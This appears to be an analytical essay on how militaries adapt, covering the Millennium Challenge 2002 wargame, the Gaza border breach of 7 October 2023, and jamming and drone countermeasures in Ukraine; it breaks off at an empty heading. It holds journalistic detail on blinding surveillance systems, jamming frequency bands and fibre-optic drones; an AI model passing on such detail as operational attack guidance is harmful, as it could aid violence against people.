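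Blue handled Red's communications similarly. The assessment database described how Red's general commanded his forces, and the controllers scripted intelligence during the game that drew attention to this description. Blue still seemed to rely on its usual technical countermeasures. Van Riper gives an example from the controllers' own intelligence cell, which used a computer model to estimate how Blue's attacks had affected Red's communications. Its staff assumed that once Blue had destroyed certain nodes, Red would switch to mobile phones and satellite links, which Blue could intercept. They dropped this assumption only after detailed briefings on how Red worked.

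The database therefore described Red accurately, but the cell interpreted Blue's attacks according to a mistaken assumption about Red. In Boyd's terms, Blue had observed Red well enough but failed to revise its orientation. Adding facts about an opponent to a database won't help if the people and models downstream still rely on assumptions that contradict those facts.

Cash, who could see both sides during the game, supports part of this. He said the assessment had "obviously" failed, since the staff had no idea a strike was coming, but that Bell did sense it. Bell was talking almost around the clock with other commanders over a new shared network, and his staff's recommendations did not match his instincts. Blue did not act on those instincts in time to save the fleet. Cash blamed the staff's failure on the difficulty of merging so much intelligence, and on a planning procedure that the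 command had not changed when it introduced the new tools. A reporter asked whether he had hit an "artificial intelligence wall", where a commander sees something that a staff following set procedures cannot. Cash agreed, but said somebody would have to prove it.

Inexperience may also explain the failure. The command had spent 18 months preparing one Army headquarters for the game, but the Army sent that headquarters to Afghanistan in June. Bell's headquarters took over with less than two weeks to get ready. Staff who had worked with the database for longer might have connected the summary of 15 July with the ultimatum and the rehearsal.

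The command's most striking example of the assessment at work was a plan for a special operations raid on Red's terrorist allies. Bell praised the plan in a review on 1 August as a way to get a large result without a large force. Cash later told reporters about a similar choice, in which Bell concluded from an assessment matrix that striking two people would achieve more than a conventional attack. Van Riper says that the information for the raid came straight from a special operations cell among the controllers, and that staff only afterwards tied it to the database. If he is right, the assessment missed Red's main attack and got credit for a success it did not produce.

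The assessment also failed to keep Blue informed of the damage it had done. Van Riper describes a Blue action connected with a transport flight on the night of 30 July. The Pentagon still withholds the details. Civilians died because the action cut off their medical care. Blue was worried about Red's long-range air-defence missiles, but had apparently not noticed that its earlier attacks had destroyed them all.

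### Nineteen ships or four

A retired naval officer with 30 years in surface warfare judged how badly each hit had damaged Blue's ships. The usual total, which Zenko also gives, is 19 ships sunk, including an aircraft carrier. That number is uncertain, because OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*, which draws on the newsletter Inside the Pentagon, puts the entire fleet that Red set out to attack at 16 ships.

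The controllers ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. They listed many ships as fully operational that the naval officer had judged destroyed or out of action. According to Van Riper, the controllers based their ruling on the minimum number of ships Blue needed to continue the exercise, not on an estimate of the damage.

The expert's count has problems too, because the simulation put Blue at an unfair disadvantage. A later check found that one kind of Blue missile could not shoot down air-launched missiles in the simulation. The naval officer then removed every hit from an air-launched missile, which reduced the losses by only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*.

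Kernan and Cash described two more serious flaws. Commercial shipping confined the live amphibious ships to fixed lanes near the coast. The simulation moved Blue's virtual fleet to match, which put ships that would normally have stayed over the horizon within sight of the shore, and Red attacked at about that moment. The simulated ships' self-defence systems also began firing at civilian aircraft and shipping, so the controllers switched them off. Removing the air-launched hits corrects neither flaw. Kernan thought the disabled defences might explain the losses to cruise missiles, but said he had not yet looked into it.

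Other flaws in the exercise hurt Red. The simulation did not properly represent equipment that should have protected Red's air-defence missiles from guided bombs. Blue shot down ballistic missiles with interceptors that it could not have owned. By Van Riper's count, it fired 67 more than would have been available even if the first 50 of the right type had arrived a year early. Red's terrorists attacked Blue's bases and supply routes, but the controllers did not work out the effects of most of these attacks.

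With errors this large in both directions, nobody can say how many ships Blue would have lost in an accurate simulation. But the errors do not explain why the staff failed to expect an attack. Cash made the same point when a reporter pressed him about the Navy's excuses.

### Control of Red changes hands

Kernan had the virtual fleet refloated because real troops were waiting to land by air and sea, and some of their transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Van Riper still commanded Red for two days. On 29 July the exercise director began giving instructions on Red's operations directly to Red's chief of staff. The director explained that Blue had not yet created the conditions for its landings, meaning that Red's defences were still too strong.

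Van Riper reproduces some of the controllers' messages from that day. One lists Red's air-defence units and notes which had their radars transmitting. A transmitting radar makes a launcher easy to find and attack. Under the plan, Red would first keep those radars on and absorb Blue's strikes. If that did not clear the way, the controllers would turn the launchers off. A second message is about a safe corridor past Red's coastal missiles. Zenko adds that the controllers forbade Red to fire on the aircraft carrying Blue's troops.

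In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Expeditionary Test*, the general in charge of Blue's air component credited stealth aircraft with breaking open Red's air defences. He may have been talking about a different part of the game, but before relying on his claim, an analyst would need to know how many of the launchers had their radars on because the controllers had ordered it.

Red also lost the use of its chemical weapons. Van Riper intended to use nerve agent if Blue invaded the mainland, but the exercise director refused because this did not fit the general's "persona". Van Riper answered that the persona supplied to him clearly included a readiness to use it. Controllers refused a second request on 1 August because Blue's response would have involved information above the exercise's classification level. Two days later, Blue's senior mentor, the retired officer advising Bell's team, gained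 control over where the weapons were located.

On 5 August the controllers told Red to surrender two of four disputed islands because Blue could not assemble enough force to attack all four. Red's general was in hiding, and his location had been in the simulation since 1 August. This was one of the clearest tests in the game of whether Blue could find a hidden person, and Blue's sensors had not found him. From 5 August the controllers scripted his location so that Blue could find him, and on 9 August Blue killed him in a raid the controllers had planned in advance.

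### The case for scripting

Kernan argued that Van Riper had judged Millennium Challenge as an exercise when it was an experiment. An exercise measures how well troops carry out existing doctrine, while an experiment tests whether a new idea works, so its organisers have to make sure that each planned event takes place. If Red had contaminated the landing zone, a real force would have waited or gone elsewhere, but these troops had no spare days and few other training areas. The blog commentary *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* reproduces the simplest argument for refloating the fleet, which came from General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He argued that reviving a player who dies on the first day gives the organisers 13 more days of results.

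Pace gave a sound reason for reviving forces. Wargames often do this, and leaving thousands of troops idle would have been a waste. But his reason does not justify the orders after 29 July, because the command could have scripted the live landings and let Red continue freely in a separate run of the simulation. Kernan said that simulations are good for this because organisers can stop, reset and try again.

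Van Riper and Kernan disagreed less than their quarrel suggests. Van Riper accepted that the game might have helped staffs develop procedures, and Kernan accepted that much of what Van Riper said was valid from Red's position. U.S. Joint Forces Command's 752-page *Millenium Challenge 2002 Final Report* later conceded, as Zenko found, that the command had constrained Red until "the end state was scripted", and that this had ensured a Blue victory. The report also called the game the command's "most extensive and realistic assessment" of the concepts so far.

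The remaining dispute is over what the command claimed afterwards. Gary Anderson and Dave Dilegge both served on a Pentagon red team that supported the game. In *Six Rules for Wargaming*, published by War on the Rocks, they write that the deputy commander declared the concepts validated, which drove Van Riper to go public. They object that the people who had developed the concepts also supervised the controllers, both teams and the analysis, and so could overrule awkward results. By September Kernan was more careful, putting forward only two of his four main concepts and saying that effects-based operations and the operational net assessment were not ready.

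### Popular versions

Van Riper's report lists small boats, along with fishing vessels, pirates and captured freighters, among the assets that had minimal effects, although most people know the game as the story of a cunning general who sank the American fleet with speedboats and motorcycle messengers. At the September briefing, a reporter said Van Riper attributed most of the losses to cruise missiles. Red's communications were primitive, but its weapons included ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and modern air defences.

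Jones, the journalist whose request led to the declassification, writes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that after the fleet was refloated, Blue could initiate combat but Red could not. According to Van Riper's report, that rule applied only to the night shift. Jones also describes Van Riper's report as an after-action report of the exercise, although it is one participant's account and covers only what Red could see.

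Nextgov's *Intercepts* (2002) reported that Van Riper had quit halfway through the game. He stopped commanding Red six days in, after the controllers had begun bypassing him, but he stayed on as an adviser until the end. Anderson and Dilegge say the controllers restored the fleet several times and weakened Red each time. Neither Van Riper nor Zenko describes more than one restoration.

### What one game can support

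The game is indirect evidence about AI, because the assessment was a hand-built matrix. A modern system might well have linked the rehearsals to the ultimatum and raised an alert. But Blue's analysts had recognised the rehearsals without such a system, and the staff still did not expect the strike. A better warning from software would also have to change what the staff expected.

The game illustrates the difference between executing quickly and adapting quickly. Blue's communications worked very well. While flying from Norfolk to a command ship, Bell could plan with more than 400 commanders and planners and was out of contact for only about 15 minutes. Kernan wanted to buy the system immediately. But faster planning did not help the staff notice that Red had prepared something they had not planned for.

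The evidence for mission command is weaker. Red did well with loose control, as organisational theory predicts against an opponent that depends on intercepting communications. But Van Riper had planned, rehearsed and timed the strike centrally, and he attacked before Blue did. Any commander who knows the enemy's deadline and strikes first has a large advantage, whatever his style of command.

Anderson and Dilegge argue that a single wargame can never validate a concept, though a series of games can discredit a bad one. By the same reasoning, the loss of Blue's fleet in one game cannot show that a data-driven headquarters will always lose. A fair repeat would have kept the ships over the horizon with working defences, let Red act freely, and given Blue's staff time to learn the database.

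The game might still have measured how quickly Blue corrected its mistakes, which matters more for judging such a headquarters than the number of ships it lost. Zenko writes that after Blue's ships were refloated, Bell's team applied the lessons of the first attack and fended off Red's later ones. That suggests Blue could learn quickly after a heavy loss. Testing this would have required Red to respond to Blue's new defences with new tactics, but the controllers took over Red's decisions two days after the strike.

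## The Gaza border surveillance system on 7 October 2023

Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, had years to study the Israeli surveillance system on the border and could choose when to attack it. Unlike Red in Millennium Challenge, it faced no controllers who could take decisions away from it. On 7 October 2023 its fighters broke through, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. The Israeli army, like Blue in 2002, already had a description of the attack on file. The army's own investigators, who published their findings from 2025 on, found at least as much wrong with how officers had handled warnings as with the technology at the fence, which has been the subject of much of the public argument.

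### The barrier and the people behind it

The barrier was about 40 miles long and six metres high, with concrete deep underground to block tunnels. In 2021 Israel finished an upgrade that cost more than a billion dollars. PBS's *Failure at the Fence*, made with The Washington Post, describes the equipment. Towers carried cameras, infrared sensors and radar that could pick out a person almost six miles away, according to the manufacturer. Seven balloons with older cameras watched the most likely trouble spots, though three were out of service on the day of the attack. Observers in monitoring centres, mostly young women doing their military service, watched the footage and radioed what they saw to nearby troops. Towers with heavy machine guns, which soldiers nicknamed "Sees-Fires", stood every few hundred yards.

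Very little of the border system was AI, although Israeli leaders promoted a "smart wall". *How Hamas broke through Israel's border defenses during Oct. 7 attack* describes towers that relied "partly on automation, partly on remote control". According to PBS, sensors raised an alert, and a soldier then decided whether to fire the gun by remote control. The two accounts agree if the automation ended with the alert, and neither describes software that judged who was hostile. Rotem Horowitz, who monitored the camera feeds for two years, said operators had to see a weapon and a threat clearly before acting, and usually fired near people to scare them off. In kill-chain terms, software helped to find people, while soldiers identified them, approved the shot and fired.

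The intelligence units behind the fence had adopted newer software. Roni Numa, a retired general who led an inquiry into the army's handling of Hamas's attack plan, said he was shocked to find "very serious people" who believed that speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture (Israel National News, *October 7th massacre*, 2026). His remark is good evidence that some people held this belief, but he did not name a message that the software had garbled or missed.

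The system also had a structural weakness. Dany Tirza, a retired colonel who once ran the army's fence administration, told PBS that command of the whole area depended on one control system.

### How Hamas studied it

The best evidence of Hamas's preparation is a manual for attacking Nahal Oz, a base less than a kilometre from the border. Israeli soldiers found it in Gaza during the war. According to Ynet's *Lone guard, breached fence, abandoned posts*, Hamas had compiled it from drone flights, army statements in the media, and hundreds of photos and videos that soldiers had posted from inside the base. Hamas's planners knew where each commander slept, where the fence had gaps, and that the army sent about half the combat troops home at weekends. According to JNS's *Internal IDF probe*, they recommended attacking at first light on a weekend or Jewish holiday.

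Hamas also watched Israeli drills to find out how long help would take to arrive. Its planners estimated that a tank would need 15 minutes to reach Nahal Oz, so they gave their fighters 15 minutes to take the base before help came. They rehearsed the attack on a model of the base.

For the rest of the border, Hamas fighters carried satellite images marked with coded locations, and documents listing the surveillance systems. Hamas had also hacked security cameras in Israel. The army knew that some had been hacked, but Israel Hayom's *Jaw-dropping findings* (2024) reports that the army learned how good Hamas's intelligence was only when its troops seized servers in Gaza. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports that protests at the fence gave Hamas cover to place explosives along it.

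### The attack on the sensors and links

Hamas called the opening stage the "blinding plan". Heavy rocket fire began at 6:29 a.m., sending Israeli soldiers into shelters and masking the sound of snipers shooting at cameras. Drones dropped explosives on observation towers and some of the remote-controlled guns. According to the Middle East Institute, drones also hit the generators of communications towers, and the attackers jammed the army's headquarters for southern Gaza. At Kissufim, a village less than a mile from the border, gunmen attacked the communications masts first. These attacks overlapped, so they can't be put in a strict order.

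Early press reports put the number of drones above 100. Ynet's *Minute by minute, IDF orders issued in response to 1st wave* gives the army's later figures of 57 drones, 114 openings in the fence and 5,500 attackers. The sequence of events is clearest around Nahal Oz and the nearby Paga outpost, whose mortars were meant to support the base. Ynet's *IDF probe* covers the army's inquiry into Paga, presented in September 2026.

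| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:15 | Hamas fighters set off for the fence |
| 6:29 | Rocket fire begins |
| 6:31 | An observer reports the first group before it breaks through the fence |
| 6:33 | A second observer reports an explosion at the fence |
| 6:38 | A third reports a mass crossing a kilometre from the base; the observers cannot get through to Paga to ask for mortar fire |
| 6:42 | The observers' commander radios the positions of both sides to all forces; the brigade sends its reserves |
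| 6:55 | Nine attackers enter the Paga outpost |
| 7:08 | More than 40 attackers break into the Nahal Oz base |
| 8:06 | The army announces a "combined attack" |
| 12:00 | The command post burns, with 22 soldiers in it and the room next door |

Hamas only partly blinded the system. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research body, states that Hamas immediately made the sensors useless. But the observers at Nahal Oz could still see and report, and a gun tower near Kissufim fired on approaching fighters. PBS verified attacks on at least two of the gun towers marked on a captured map, but could not tell from the video how badly they were damaged. At Paga, the army's investigators found that Hamas had disabled systems that would have given the defenders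 a significant advantage.

Losing communications probably did more harm than losing the cameras. A reserve officer quoted by Rubin and Morris said Hamas wrecked the communications of the regional command centre near Re'im, including the equipment that activated the fence sensors. Tirza said helicopter crews could not shoot because nobody on the ground could tell them which forces were Israeli. A training base at Zikim belonged to a separate command centre and kept its radio and telephone links. Its commander lost seven soldiers but held the base. This fits accident theory's predictions about independent backups, but one base is limited evidence, and Zikim may have faced a weaker assault.

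The army's procedures made things worse at Nahal Oz. Soldiers ran to the shelters because nobody had trained them to do anything else during an attack on a base, Israel Hayom (2025) reports. The radio code "purple rain" had once been an order to take up positions in case shelling was the start of a ground assault, but by 2023 troops understood it mainly as a rocket alarm. Two tank crews killed several attackers inside the base, then drove to the border, as their training required, "because the enemy is in Gaza". The army had prepared the command post for rockets and mortars but had never planned to defend it against a ground attack.

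Senior commanders also had an outdated view of the threat. Israel National News reports that when the attack began, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, first asked the division commander about a possible tunnel. Hamas used no tunnels. The army took about ten hours to regain control of the area, according to TRT World.

### The plan on file

Israeli intelligence had discovered the outline of Hamas's plan in 2018 and obtained a detailed version in May 2022. The army code-named it "Jericho Wall". The 40-page document described an attack to be launched on a Jewish holiday or sabbath, with drones knocking out cameras and communications before fighters attacked villages and bases.

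Some officers took the invasion plan seriously. Hanauer and Connell describe a briefing in July 2022 in which the intelligence officer of the Gaza Division, which guarded the border, called it the gravest threat to Israel's defences. That month Yaron Finkelman, then head of the Operations Division, ordered preparations based on the plan, but nobody carried them out, according to Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. Some officers who later reviewed the plan did not know about the 2018 discovery, from which they would have learned that Hamas had been developing it for years. Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, heard of the plan only after the attack.

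The army assumed that Hamas was deterred and preferred calm, because it wanted to govern Gaza and benefit from work permits and foreign money. Southern Command, the headquarters above the Gaza Division, therefore prepared for a worst case of about 70 attackers entering at two places. The army later counted nearly 80 times that many.

Lower-ranking soldiers kept finding evidence against the assumption. Observers saw men study the fence with maps, and saw fighters practise attacks on models of observation posts and a tank. Visits to the fence increased from once or twice a week to daily, then became nearly constant. Superiors told one observer that the men were farmers, and a senior commander threatened another with a court-martial if she kept talking "nonsense". In July 2023 a non-commissioned officer known as V, in the signals intelligence Unit 8200, reported that several battalions of Hamas's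 elite force were practising twice a week to seize Israeli villages. She called it "preparation for the real thing". A lieutenant colonel replied that her scenario sounded imaginary.

The army had ways to challenge a consensus, but they did not work. Military intelligence had kept a Devil's Advocate unit since the surprise attack of 1973. By 2023 it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists. In late September its head argued in writing and in person that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, but he failed to persuade his superiors. Southern Command also set up red teams to question its assumptions, and they largely agreed with the prevailing view when they reported at the end of September.

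About six hours before the attack, Israeli intelligence learned that several dozen Hamas members had activated Israeli SIM cards. Hamas had done this in earlier exercises, so the officers who discussed it thought it was another exercise. Finkelman, who by then led Southern Command, had warned in 2022 that Hamas might disguise an attack as a drill, or that Israelis might think its preparations were driven by fear of an Israeli strike. Zitun reports that Finkelman misread the preparations in both of these ways at 3 a.m. on 7 October. To protect intelligence sources, nobody passed the night's warnings down to the battalions on the border.

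By 7 October 2023, the army had known for 17 months of a way to defeat its border defence but had not finished correcting the weakness.

### What the inquiries settled

The army's first main inquiries, in February 2025, concluded that nobody had seen any sign of the attack, "not even at the lowest intelligence level", but this cannot be right because the same inquiries listed at least ten warning signs over two years. A committee led by the retired general Sami Turgeman later reviewed the army's investigations and concluded that units had held "high-quality and exceptional intelligence" and that the army had not acted on it, according to TRT World's *Israel's army chief calls for 'systemic' probe into October 7 'failures'*. In October 2026, when the army closed its inquiries, the new chief of staff gave V a certificate of appreciation, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded,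 vows larger military* (2026).

The army conducted these investigations itself, and Numa's mandate did not cover politicians. The inquiry into the fall of Nahal Oz did not examine how commanders had treated the observers' warnings. *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?* (Helm, 2026) reports critics' fears that evidence will disappear while the country waits for a state commission. The habit of silencing warnings may also have persisted. *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, August 2026) describes a report by the October Council, a group representing victims' families, in which observers and soldiers said that people were still afraid to raise warnings.

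### Technology, troops, judgement or deception

*How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*, in The Christian Science Monitor, reports that Israel's army and its domestic security service, Shin Bet, have blamed a reliance on technology at the expense of people. The strongest evidence for this is that confidence in the barrier led the army to post fewer troops behind it. But the observers saw Hamas's rehearsals through the system's cameras. Reliance on technology also does not explain why Israel gave up some of its most useful technical collection. In 2021 Unit 8200 reduced its coverage of Gaza and paused it at night and on weekends. It also stopped intercepting Hamas's walkie-talkies because it thought this a waste of effort. The same year the army closed a unit that monitored Arabic social media.

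More troops would have saved lives. Nahal Oz had 162 soldiers that morning, about half the weekday number, and one sentry on duty. Meir Ohayon, who commanded one of the first battalions to respond, said he could have got his fighters into position with an hour's warning. But the army had chosen these numbers because it expected small raids at most.

Hamas deceived Israel about its intention to attack. Its repeated drills made the real preparations look routine, and its apparent interest in calm fitted what Israeli leaders wanted to believe. The deception was easier because the army had already decided that Hamas did not intend to attack. Hamas was open about its capabilities, though, and posted training videos publicly. The army also has a reason to stress the deception, since it makes the failure look less avoidable.

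The wrong assessment is the best explanation because it accounts for most of the others. It justified the thin garrisons and the cuts in collection, and it gave officers a reason to reject each new warning. Hanauer and Connell similarly blame leaders who would not question their assumptions. Their study relies heavily on press reports, which may reflect officials' attempts to shift the blame, and warnings are always clearer in hindsight. But the army's own later committee came to much the same view of the warnings.

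### What a better algorithm could have changed

Software could have helped most in the months before the attack. It could easily have counted how often people approached the fence and flagged the increase, and it could have compared each new drill with the captured plan. Hanauer and Connell write that after senior officers dismissed the plan as an aspiration, nobody ordered analysts to look for signs that Hamas was carrying it out. A program could have kept looking after officers lost interest, if somebody had set it up. Speech recognition might also have made it practical to keep listening to the walkie-talkies, with Arabic speakers checking the suspicious conversations.

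A prediction model would have been less reliable. There had never been an invasion, so a model trained on past SIM-card activations would have learned that they preceded exercises. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) reports that an intelligence officer consulted the army's existing set of warning indicators when he heard about the SIM cards. Such indicators help only if they look different before an attack than before a drill. If Hamas activated SIM cards equally reliably before both, the activation would not change an officer's estimate of the likelihood of an attack, whether that estimate was 1% or 20%.

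Even a 1% chance of attack could have justified an alert if being surprised would do more than 100 times as much harm as the alert. In general, an alert is worthwhile when the probability of attack is greater than A/S, where A is the loss from a night's alert and S is the loss from being surprised. Commanders would still have had to weigh the risk of exposing a source and the exhaustion that repeated false alarms cause. Software could estimate the probability, but officers would have to decide how much risk to accept.

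A better algorithm could have changed little at the fence. The barrier's designers never meant it to stop an army, and software could not have repaired wrecked masts or supplied the missing guards. Observers reported the first attackers two minutes after the rockets began, and Hanauer and Connell estimate that even working sensors would have given only several minutes' notice. Guns that fired without waiting for an operator might have hit more attackers, but the same guns faced protesters and farmers on ordinary days, and Hamas had brought drones to destroy them.

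Software might not have persuaded the officer either. V's warning was correct and clearly written, and he would probably have called the same conclusion imaginary if it had come from a program. Automation bias might have made him trust the program more, but it would have made him trust it just as much if its designers had assumed that Hamas was deterred.

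## Jamming, drones and countermeasures in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine offers more evidence of how fast opposing armies adapt to each other than the Gaza border defence, which fell in a single morning. Since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, both armies have had to replace weapons and tactics many times, and soldiers, officials and researchers have reported dates and hit rates for some of these changes. Few of the weapons used AI, especially in the early years, but their users had to keep correcting for enemy countermeasures, as users of an AI-assisted pipeline must.

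### The Excalibur shell

Excalibur is an American 155 mm artillery shell that steers towards coordinates the crew enters before firing. Motion sensors estimate the shell's position in flight, and GPS signals correct the estimate. Kyiv Post explains that a jammer can drown out these signals or send false ones, making the shell drift off course.

The best-known figure for the shell's decline is a fall in hit rate from 70% to 6% in six weeks. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, gave it in written testimony to a congressional hearing on military software on 13 March 2024 (*Statement of Dr. Daniel Patt*, 2024). A footnote credits the figure to Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, but names no publication, so a reader can't check how many shells it covers, who counted the hits or when the six weeks began. But Defense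 One (2024) quoted Patt that month as saying that the fall took a few months. It also quoted him as saying that Ukrainian radios lasted about three weeks before the Russians found a countermeasure, whereas he said about three months in his testimony.

Ukrainian records fit the slower account of the decline. Confidential assessments that Ukraine's military command wrote between autumn 2023 and April 2024 put the shell's hit rate above 50% in early 2023 and below 10% several months later, according to a Washington Post article reprinted by Sun Journal. Kyiv Post, citing The New York Times, adds that the data cover nearly 3,000 shells fired on three fronts between December 2022 and August 2023, with a hit rate of 55% in January and 6% in August. General Valerii Zaluzhny, who then led Ukraine's armed forces, also said publicly, apparently in 2023, that Russian jamming had sharply reduced the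 shell's effectiveness, according to The EurAsian Times' *Touted As 'Biggest Threat' To Russian Military*. The decline is well supported even without the testimony, but these sources don't support the claim that it took six weeks.

The Ukrainian data have their own limits. Observers counted hits by eye. Crews fired far fewer shells in the later months, and nobody saw where many of them landed, so the 6% may come from a small sample. Kyiv Post notes that the published accounts never define a hit. Crews in a hurry may have skipped some of the calculations the shell needs, and coordinates taken from drone video may have been wrong from the start. Other Western guided shells also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody has explained why.

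The cost figures that Kyiv Post relays do not match the hit rates either. A successful strike cost $300,000 in January and $1.9 million in August, when one shell in 19 hit. The August figures imply a price of $100,000 a shell. At that price, $300,000 in January would buy three shells per hit, a hit rate of 33% instead of 55%. Perhaps the analysts used a stricter standard for a successful strike than for a hit.

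The shell was not fixed in time, and most crews had given up on it by about November 2023, when the United States stopped sending it. Two artillery commanders confirmed that Ukraine no longer used it, according to The Japan Times (2024). A senior Ukrainian official told The Washington Post that Kyiv had passed its findings to Washington and got no response. An American defence official denied that bureaucracy had slowed the response and said that fixes had sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples.

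Defense One (2023) reported that the United States had sped up its shipments to Ukraine by as much as 30% and that its staff used Maven to plan them. Faster deliveries could not make up for jamming, because a shell that has lost its guidance misses no matter how soon it reaches the gun.

### A bomb that its makers repaired

The Joint Direct Attack Munition, or JDAM, is a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one. Ukraine first used it in February 2023, surprising the Russians. Within weeks success rates dropped, and bombs missed by anything from 65 feet to three-quarters of a mile. RUSI's *Jamming JDAM* described in June how leaked American documents had also raised the problem. After Ukraine reported it, the makers delivered a system in May that resisted jamming better. Russia stepped up its countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July, but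 it stayed above 60% for much of the year.

Losing GPS does not fully explain the worst misses. The U.S. Air Force expects a JDAM without GPS to land within about 30 metres of its target half the time, provided the aircraft gives it an accurate starting position. Kyiv Post notes that Ukraine's Soviet-built jets may not have been able to give the bombs all the data a Western aircraft would. The Russians may also have fed the bombs false signals. The jamming therefore exposed a weakness that came partly from fitting an American kit to Soviet-built aircraft.

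Ukraine had some ways around the jamming. American GBU-39 bombs, which arrived in November 2023, hit their targets almost 90% of the time, according to the assessments. British Storm Shadow missiles have two navigation systems besides GPS, one of which compares the ground below with a stored map. Ukrainian crews also sent drones to destroy known jammers before firing GPS-guided rockets. The Ukrainian officials still expected any weapon that worked in 2024 to become much less effective within a year.

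### From radio control to cables and cameras

The longest series of measures and countermeasures involves first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that pilots steer using live video in their goggles. Ukraine's use of drones grew from about 10,000 a month in 2024 to more than 200,000 a month in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on interviews with 38 soldiers, manufacturers and specialists. She cites an estimate that drones now cause about 80% of battlefield casualties.

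In 2023, most FPV drones took their commands over two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. Many also sent analogue video on one main frequency. A defender who knew that frequency could watch the pilot's video on a portable receiver and work out the target. Jammers could flood the command bands with noise, causing the pilot to lose the drone.

Drone pilots and makers responded to jamming by changing frequencies. By 2025 the drones used bands from 300–400 megahertz up to 1,200, so a defender needed many more jammers to cover them. Neither army had enough to protect the whole front. Makers also moved to digital video that hops between frequencies, which is much harder to intercept. Gosselin-Malo (2025), in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs*, interviewed a Ukrainian drone trainer about this contest, in which crews look for brief gaps in the jamming and fly through them.

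Estimates of how long each round lasted vary. People usually quote Patt's two figures for radios, three weeks and three months, while one of Molloy's interviewees said that developments changed weekly. These may all be true, since units can adjust a setting every week while the design as a whole lasts for months.

Russia then removed the radio link. On 7 March 2024 Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist known as Flash, documented Russian FPV drones that trailed a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries commands and video, so a jammer has no signal to attack. Molloy writes that Ukrainians copied the idea within a week but took much longer to make the drones in quantity. The drones' typical range was 15 to 25 kilometres in January 2026, and later reports put it at 40 to 50. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables* that fibre-optic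 drones rose from about a fifth of the drones the Guard used to 70% by September 2026.

Fibre has its own weaknesses. The spool's weight reduces the amount of explosives a drone can carry. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, pilots had to fly slowly to keep the cable from snagging, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns. One soldier told Molloy that hitting a drone at 300 metres with a rifle was nearly impossible. Still, two and a half years after Flash's report, defenders could not jam the link and had to destroy the drone, its cable or its crew.

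Drones can also get round jamming with software that guides the last stretch of flight. The pilot flies to the area and picks a target, and if the link fails, an onboard computer keeps the target in the camera's view and steers towards it. UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* calls this reacquiring the target. Military analyst Oleksii Hetman explains that the computer compares the camera image with stored examples and adjusts the motors or control surfaces accordingly. In kill-chain terms, a person finds and identifies the target, and the software tracks it.

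Some systems let an operator send a drone towards an area where it will search for and identify a target by itself. An expert interviewed by UNN thought people would still be needed in the medium term, because a drone that flies 200 kilometres alone may make an error on the way and endanger its own side or civilians.

Jamming the link no longer stops a drone that has terminal guidance, but anything that changes the camera's view might, such as netting, smoke or a decoy. The mechanism is well understood, but that doesn't show how often these drones hit their targets. A useful test would compare hit rates with and without the guidance software when the same crews attack the same kinds of target under the same jamming.

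### Long-range drones

Russia's Shahed drones, which it builds under the name Geran, fly hundreds of kilometres to hit cities and power stations. In *Russia's Drone Strikes Triple in Effectiveness, Ukrainian Officials Warn*, Petriv reports Ukrainian air force officials' estimates that 5% reached their targets in the first quarter of 2025 and 15% in the second. Ukraine's defences then recovered, partly through the use of cheap drones that hunt other drones. Soldiers had thought this impossible when an instructor proposed it around 2023, but a Ukrainian unit first brought down a fixed-wing drone this way in February 2024. By May 2026 Ukraine was intercepting 92% of Shahed-type drones, according to Molloy.

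From late summer 2026, Russia next turned to faster, jet-powered Gerans, which existing interceptors struggled to catch. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine intercepting more Russian Geran-4 jet-powered drones, General Staff says* reports that Ukraine shot down nearly 60% of the Geran-4 model over three months, compared with about 95% of the older drones earlier. Antena 3's *Ucraina doboară până la 80% din dronele rusești cu reacție*, a Romanian article, reports that the interception rate rose from about 60% in early September to 77% by mid-October. In those six weeks, Ukraine recovered about half of the drop from 95%.

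The recovery depended partly on an American company. Many interceptors need Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite service, to fly fast enough. A restriction on the service from 14 to 24 October coincided with a fall in the interception rate from 77% to 74%, according to figures from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, reported in Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026). Such a small drop over ten days could be chance, but relying on a single supplier for so many interceptors is still a weakness that an opponent would want to exploit.

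Russia has also made its weapons harder to jam. Some Geran drones now compare the ground below with stored images from Google's maps, so losing the satellite signal matters less (Murdoch, *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, 2026). Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming, and researchers attribute this to better satellite guidance (Militarnyi, *Researchers*, 2026).

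Ukraine's long-range drones have met the same resistance. The Ukrainian company Fire Point introduced its FP-1 in late 2024 and caught Russian air defences by surprise. The drone's success rate then went through a long, steep decline, and the company saw signs of recovery only in June 2026, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving*. A RUSI study, summarised by Euromaidan Press (2025), found that less than 10% of Ukraine's long-range munitions had reached a target. Against well-defended sites, about 10 out of 100 to 150 drones got through, and their small warheads often did damage that the Russians could quickly repair.

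### How the two armies learn

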